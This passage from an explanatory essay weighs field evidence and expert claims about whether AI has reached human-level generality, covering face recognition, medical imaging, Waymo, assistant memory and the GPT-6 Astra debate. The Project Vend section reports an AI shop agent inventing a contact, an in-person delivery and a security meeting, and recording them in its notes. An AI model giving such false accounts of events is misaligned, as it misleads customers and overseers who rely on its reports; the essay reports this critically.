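In 2024, police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud after a face recognition match. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), prosecutors dropped the charges once he showed he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his lawsuit against the detective, ruling that an uncorroborated match cannot justify an arrest. According to his complaint, the department's own policy is to treat a match only as a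 lead.

Osorio's case shows how a narrow system can match strangers' faces better than people do without using any other information about them. He was cleared by a fact about where he had been, which a similarity score does not take into account. The gallery can attach a name or a case number to a photograph, but the program compares only the faces. Ines used this kind of fact when she wondered what Otto was doing in the shop. A detective who had asked a similar question might have found Osorio's alibi before arresting him.

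### X-rays from another hospital

Medical classifiers face a different problem, because images vary from hospital to hospital. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, John Zech and colleagues (2018) used about 158,000 X-rays from three American hospital systems, training networks on one or two of the systems and testing them on the rest. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from hospital systems they hadn't been trained on.

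The networks did worse on X-rays from elsewhere partly because they could use the hospital an X-ray came from as a clue to pneumonia. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% at the National Institutes of Health, and the networks could tell the two sources apart more than 99.9% of the time. A program that ignored the lungs and rated every Mount Sinai X-ray as more suspicious would get an AUC of 0.86 on a mixture from both places. The network trained on both scored 0.93 on new X-rays from them, but only 0.82 on X-rays from Indiana, where knowing the hospital no longer helped.

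The labels may explain some of the drop. Software extracted many of them from doctors' written reports, and doctors at different hospitals may describe the same lungs differently. But the experiment leaves little doubt that a model can score well on held-out X-rays by recognising the hospital.

Later systems have done well in routine use, at least with a doctor in charge. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann et al., 2025) covered 463,094 women at 12 breast screening sites in Germany. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used an AI system and 5.7 when they didn't, and using it did not lead them to call back more women for further tests. The software also warned radiologists when they were about to dismiss a scan that it had rated highly suspicious, and these warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

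The radiologists decided when to use the system, so they may have used it on different patients or on days when they had more time. The researchers adjusted for some of these differences but could not rule out others. A randomised trial in Sweden, which Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025, avoids this weakness and found a similar benefit. Radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. Both studies tested radiologists and a classifier working together. They don't show that the classifier would do as well alone, or that it would work on images from a scanner that was not represented in its training data.

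### A closed freeway

Driverless cars have to recognise what a scene means as well as what is in it. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, from the state's freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and that one had tried to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. The department called this "an imminent hazard to public safety". The restriction stays until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

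Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, its second freeway halt of the year. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the affected areas as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

Waymo's average record is nevertheless very good. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (*Fortune*, November 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The company also says that nobody was hurt in the freeway incidents.

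These facts are compatible because unusual scenes hardly affect an average. Suppose one trip in 10,000 meets a closed road, and the car drives into the closure every time. It would still complete 99.99% of its trips properly, and its injury rate would not change until it hit someone. But the other 0.01% would matter much more to a road worker behind the cones, whom those trips endanger. The average also may not reflect safety on freeways, since Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public only in November 2025 and most of the 270 million miles were presumably on other roads.

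A person who has never seen a traffic break can usually work out that they shouldn't overtake the patrol cars. The incidents involving Waymo's cars are weak evidence that the cars lack this kind of understanding, because they don't establish a particular cause. A car may enter a closure because it failed to detect the cones, because it detected them but misjudged which lane they closed, or because its planning software gave too much weight to the map. Only the last two have much to do with understanding the scene. People also drive into construction zones, and the incidents don't show how often human drivers do so per mile on the same roads.

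### What an assistant keeps

Assistants come closest to the kind of memory Ines used, because they can carry facts from one conversation to another. OpenAI's help page *Memory FAQ* described two ways ChatGPT did this in 2025.

ChatGPT's saved memories were short written notes. If Ines mentioned that Otto was Tom's terrier, ChatGPT might save a note about it, or she could ask it to. In later conversations, the software put saved notes into the model's context window, so the model could use them without searching. ChatGPT could also draw on the chat history, including conversations that nobody had marked as important, but it did not retain every detail of them.

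Ines could read the saved notes in the settings, delete one, or tell the assistant to forget something. She could also switch memory off or open a temporary chat that didn't use it. Deleting a conversation did not delete a note saved from it, so she had to delete both to remove a fact completely. If Tom gave Otto away and she corrected the record in only one place, the other might still list Tom as the owner.

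Anthropic's developer documentation for its memory tool (2025) describes a different arrangement, meant for agents that work on long tasks. The model gets a folder of files, which it checks before starting work. It can create, edit and delete files as it goes. The developer's own software carries out these commands, so the files stay on the developer's computers, where people can inspect and correct them.

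Both designs keep mainly text, so a note about a grey terrier would have the same weakness as the captions in the controlled tests. The documentation is good evidence of what users can control, but not of how often an assistant saves the right facts or uses them at the right moment, which depends on the model and on what people tell it.

### A month of running a shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a longer test of memory, begun in early 2025, in which Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, talked to customers in a chat program and emailed people who restocked the shelves. The shop's full history would have been too long for the model's context window, so the agent had tools for keeping notes on things like its cash balance.

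Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests, including a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, and started taking advance orders at a customer's suggestion. But it lost money, partly because it sold metal cubes for less than they cost.

Claudius's clearest failure to learn involved discounts. An employee pointed out that a discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when nearly all the customers worked there. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It could have saved the decision in its notes, so it seems more likely that it failed to use its memory than that it lacked room to store the decision.

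More strangely, Claudius described events that never happened. On March 31, it referred to a conversation about restocking with someone at Andon Labs who did not exist. The next day it told customers that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blazer and tie. Its notes then recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never took place. External memory preserves errors like this one just as it preserves facts. People form false memories too, as the word-list experiments showed, but they rarely write down an invented meeting and then rely on the record.

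Anthropic reported on a second phase in December 2025. Claudius ran on newer models, had software for tracking customers and orders, and could see what each item had cost. It also had to follow fixed procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before making an offer, and a second agent acted as its manager. Weeks in which it sold at a loss became rare. Because the model, the records, the rules and the management all changed, the improvement can't be credited to better memory alone.

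The shop is still useful evidence, because Anthropic published failures that it had an interest in hiding and because nobody designing a laboratory test would have thought to include the blazer. But it was a single shop, and its customers enjoyed trying to trick the AI. A student with a spreadsheet would probably have stopped selling the cubes sooner, but no human shopkeeper was tested under the same conditions.

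### What field evidence cannot settle

Failures are harder to count outside a laboratory because somebody has to notice them. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in recent years. McConvey (2026), in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, describes one plaintiff who spent six months in jail. These cases show that serious errors happen, but calculating an error rate would also require the number of searches and the number of people wrongly arrested who never found out why.

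Wrongful arrests involving face recognition reflect police errors as well as the program's. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, blames both a lack of investigative rigour and the faulty use of face recognition. Stricter police work could reduce wrongful arrests even if the program stayed the same.

Some errors are never discovered. A wrongful arrest may come to light through a lawsuit, but an impostor who gets through a passport gate has no reason to report the mistake. Grother and colleagues therefore warn that in a test on a working system, "You don't know who is an impostor, and may not find out". NIST's laboratory tests avoid this problem because the testers know who is in each photograph, but they don't include the officer who reviews the results in practice and may be tired.

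Working with an AI may also change how well people recognise things without it. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the system was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The doctors may have come to rely on the AI. The patients they chose to examine without it may also have differed from those they examined before it arrived. Patients were not randomly assigned, so the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

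## Judgments on whether human-level generality has been reached

People who build or study AI also judge for themselves whether it has human-level generality. They can draw on experience that no test covers, such as months of daily use. But their judgments depend on what they mean by AGI as well as on what the systems can do.

### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might one day see it as the arrival of AGI. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

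Brockman did not define AGI, which he called a "gray, fuzzy thing", as quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold", which is a prediction about how people will use the term.

As more specific evidence, he cited Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 and its skill at operating a computer, which he thought particularly important, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). OpenAI's own figures, which AGI Society lists, give some reason to doubt that skill. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, compared with 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

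Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" with Astra. He gave no definition either, but in March he had accepted one from the podcaster Lex Fridman, who asked him whether AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion (Fortune, 2026). Huang replied that AGI already existed. By R&D World's account, he had in mind an app that goes viral and then dies away, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at 0%. His answer could therefore have been yes or no, depending on which company the question named.

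Nvidia sells the chips that Astra was trained on. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Huang's announcement also promised 400,000 more chips, and that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns the same day. TechSpot reports that Huang had recently dismissed the milestone as senseless on a call with investors. His financial interest doesn't make him wrong, but his post offered no evidence beyond what OpenAI and ARC Prize had already published.

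### The responses

ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI, although Brockman had cited its test. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and its games cover a small part of that. ARC Prize had said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it was not changing its standard. It also admitted that it had wrongly expected AI to go on needing more actions than people even after AI could solve the games.

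AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, compared Astra against older proposed tests, including Turing's imitation game and the coffee test, in which a machine has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. For the imitation game, it could cite only results from earlier GPT models. It also warned against crediting one system with the achievements of another. Within days of the two claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model found the proof, and Astra formalised and checked it.

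Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. His hat is probably safe. In the vision tests described earlier, Astra miscounted coloured rings and did far worse than people on questions about everyday scenes. (Nobody gave those questions to eight-year-olds, though.)

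Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, criticised OpenAI's definitions of AGI. One describes it as "generally smarter than humans", and she asked which humans, at what, and with which tools and memory. She did not believe that Astra had achieved AGI, because no definition was stable enough to judge it by. The lack of a stable definition is a good reason to withhold judgment, including the judgment that Astra falls short.

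### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, accused Huang of attempting a takeover "of a scientific question by corporate fiat", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) relayed reports that the model was a genuine advance. He was delighted that it built symbolic models of the games, an approach he had promoted for nearly a decade, but he expected plenty of problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

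Marcus wanted to see Astra attempt the ten tasks from a bet he had made in late 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected fast progress. Under their published terms, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity if a panel of judges finds that AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000. On money alone, Brundage should accept those odds only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 10/11, or about 91%.

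The tasks include laughing at the right moments in a film, mastering a new video game within hours, and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). On the day of Astra's release, Marcus posted that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of them (quoted in *On Progress Toward AGI*). Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 come close to the video game task, but the games in that benchmark are tiny compared with commercial ones.

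The list is a strange test of ordinary ability because it mixes tasks almost anyone can do, such as following a comedy, with tasks hardly anyone can do, such as writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Marcus and Brundage drew the criteria for their bet partly from an essay about matching leading humans, so a system could fail to meet them and still match most people. Forrester similarly objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence.

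### Verdicts on newer models

In November, Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, judged Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" AGI. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defined AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer, which would not include recognising Otto in a shop. He still found important areas where the model fell well behind people, but he thought simple errors were no longer the main problem.

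Tests at the research organisation Epoch AI are consistent with his "almost". In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities. This is firmer evidence than an overall impression, but it comes from one employer, whose staff are presumably better at that work than an ordinary person.

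Researchers who helped establish the term AGI also disagree about whether it applies. Musser reports that Ben Goertzel tried Astra and found that it worked faster than he did but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, declared with Peter Norvig in 2023 that AGI had been reached, because language models could do things they were not directly trained to do. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet first. Because Agüera y Arcas cares about breadth and Bach about efficient learning, they could disagree about AGI even if they agreed on every fact about these models.

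### The argument in *Nature*

The best-known scholarly case that AGI is already here came out in February 2026, months before Astra. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, are four researchers from philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, sets out their reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

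1. General intelligence means competence across many domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, with real depth in each.
2. It does not require perfection, mastery of every subject, a human-like design or superhuman ability. No individual person is perfect or has mastered everything.
3. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, so we should judge machines the same way, using increasingly demanding evidence. The first level is adequate conversation, the second is expert performance in several fields, and the third is revolutionary discovery.
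4. Leading language models have reached the first two levels. In one Turing test, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual people.
5. If individual people have general intelligence, then so do these models.

The second step is the strongest part of the argument. Critics often demand perfect reliability or brilliant discoveries, but a standard that nearly everyone fails can't define human-level intelligence. However, this reply doesn't work against demands that nearly everyone meets. For example, most people can recognise a friend they last saw eight months ago, which a language model can't do without stored notes or pictures.

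### Published replies

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the long version of a reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object that good test results don't establish flexibility in new situations. They mention a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and could then sort pictures they had never seen. The pigeons had become decent classifiers, but nobody would infer that they could reason about the people.

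Some of their evidence is out of date. They play down AI's mathematical results as recombinations of known techniques, partly because some of the solved problems were obscure, an objection that doesn't apply to Navier–Stokes. Their economic evidence, such as an estimate that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, predates the newest models. Their point about reliability holds up better, since Hong found a similar gap between test scores and real work nine months after the *Nature* article.

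The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to the third step in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. A large enough table of prepared answers could pass any typed test without being intelligent. When we credit other people with intelligence, Maudlin argued, we also rely on knowing that they are people, with brains that work much like our own. He compared this to buying fruit, where a quick look is normally enough unless you know that someone has been making convincing fakes.

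Maudlin is right that behaviour can't settle the matter by definition. But in practice no developer has a lookup table of that size, and stored answers to old questions would not explain how a model learns an unfamiliar game.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that we don't need to attribute intelligence to a language model, because its behaviour is already fully explained by its makers having optimised it to predict tokens. But this explanation applies equally to a model's right and wrong answers, so it doesn't show why the model solves one problem and fails at another. Vannacci's test also has an odd implication for people, since a complete account of the brain would count against their intelligence. He avoids this by treating human intelligence as the source of the concept, but that makes the dispute partly about the meaning of the word "intelligence".

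Others reject the question. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the *Nature* article slips from "general intelligence" to AGI, and considers the article's question a bigger problem than its argument. Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* says we must first settle what intelligence is. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes furthest, arguing that AGI is impossible and that theorems about what neural networks can approximate don't show otherwise. Even if it is right about the theorems, that removes one argument for AGI without showing that AGI can't exist.

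### Lasting memory and ordinary perception

Both sides often treat memory as a minor issue. Chen, Belkin and colleagues discuss it mainly when defending models against the charge of making things up, pointing out that people have false memories too. Commenters at Daily Nous replied that people and models make different kinds of mistakes, and that a human expert can usually say where their knowledge is weak. The experiments on calibration support the second point, at least for the openly available models tested.

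Chen, Belkin and colleagues also answer the objection that children learn from far fewer examples. They say that a chess player who took ten years to become a master plays just as well as one who took a single year. That is true of chess, where the slow learner eventually catches up, but the argument doesn't apply to Otto's case, because Ines had only one meeting to learn from.

David Duffy, another commenter, compared models to people with brain damage who can't form lasting memories, and didn't think this rules out general intelligence. The case of HM, the amnesia patient, supports his view. A language model without external memory could likewise be generally intelligent and still fail to match people at forming lasting memories, which they do every day.

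In the Stratechery interview, the interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning, and asked Brockman whether writing things down was enough. Brockman said that whether memories are stored in the weights or on a scratchpad is a detail, as long as the system can learn from its user and adapt. He was struck by how well simple notes had worked. The memory experiments support his view more strongly for retaining facts than for getting better at new problems.

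Perception gets even less attention. Duffy thought that weak spatial reasoning might be as temporary as early chatbots' trouble with arithmetic, and Astra's progress at tracing lines suggests he may be right about some of it. The *Nature* paper answers critics who say that intelligence needs a body by pointing out that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not reduce his. But Hawking could see, so his example shows that general intelligence doesn't require movement and leaves open how much ordinary perception it requires.

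### Asking about growth instead

Forecasters can avoid the word AGI by asking about its effects. Roytburg describes a survey that the economist Basil Halperin helped run, covering groups from the general public to AI researchers. Most expected AI to add about half a percentage point to economic growth. We can't tell from these forecasts how many of them thought AGI was near. A person could believe that Astra is AGI and still expect companies to take years to use it well, or could expect a boom without accepting the label.

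Halperin also looks at real (after-inflation) interest rates. His rule of thumb is that they rise by about one point for each extra percentage point of expected growth. If investors expected AI to bring growth of 10%, real rates would be near 10%, but they are far lower. He cites the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term government bond yields have fallen by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average around major model releases. This suggests to him that investors were disappointed. Investors may instead be buying safe bonds because new models frighten them, a possibility Halperin raises when he discusses share prices.

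Halperin himself thought AGI had "absolutely" not arrived. He had spent three hours supervising GPT-5.6 while it moved his playlists from one music service to another. GPT-5.6 preceded Astra, the model Huang was praising, so Halperin's experience is weak evidence about Astra.

### Facts, words and interests

Walsh and Brockman may disagree about facts, because Walsh predicted failures that anyone can look for. Marcus and Brundage may too, because they agreed in advance on tasks, judges and a date. Huang and his critics mostly disagree about the meaning of a word, since few of them would deny that an AI could make a briefly popular app, and few would claim that it could build Nvidia.

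The term AGI has mattered commercially. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft used to mention AGI, though the Stratechery interviewer believed that it no longer did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age, while the company's president was using the term to launch a product.

Critics and commentators have interests too, though usually smaller ones. Marcus has written six books and founded an AI company that Uber bought, and a public bet gives him a reason to hope that progress is slow. Mollick had early access to Fable 5.2 and opened his review by thanking readers for buying his new book. Early access can bias the first judgments of a model. Marcus complained that enthusiasts, but not sceptics, got to try Astra before its release.
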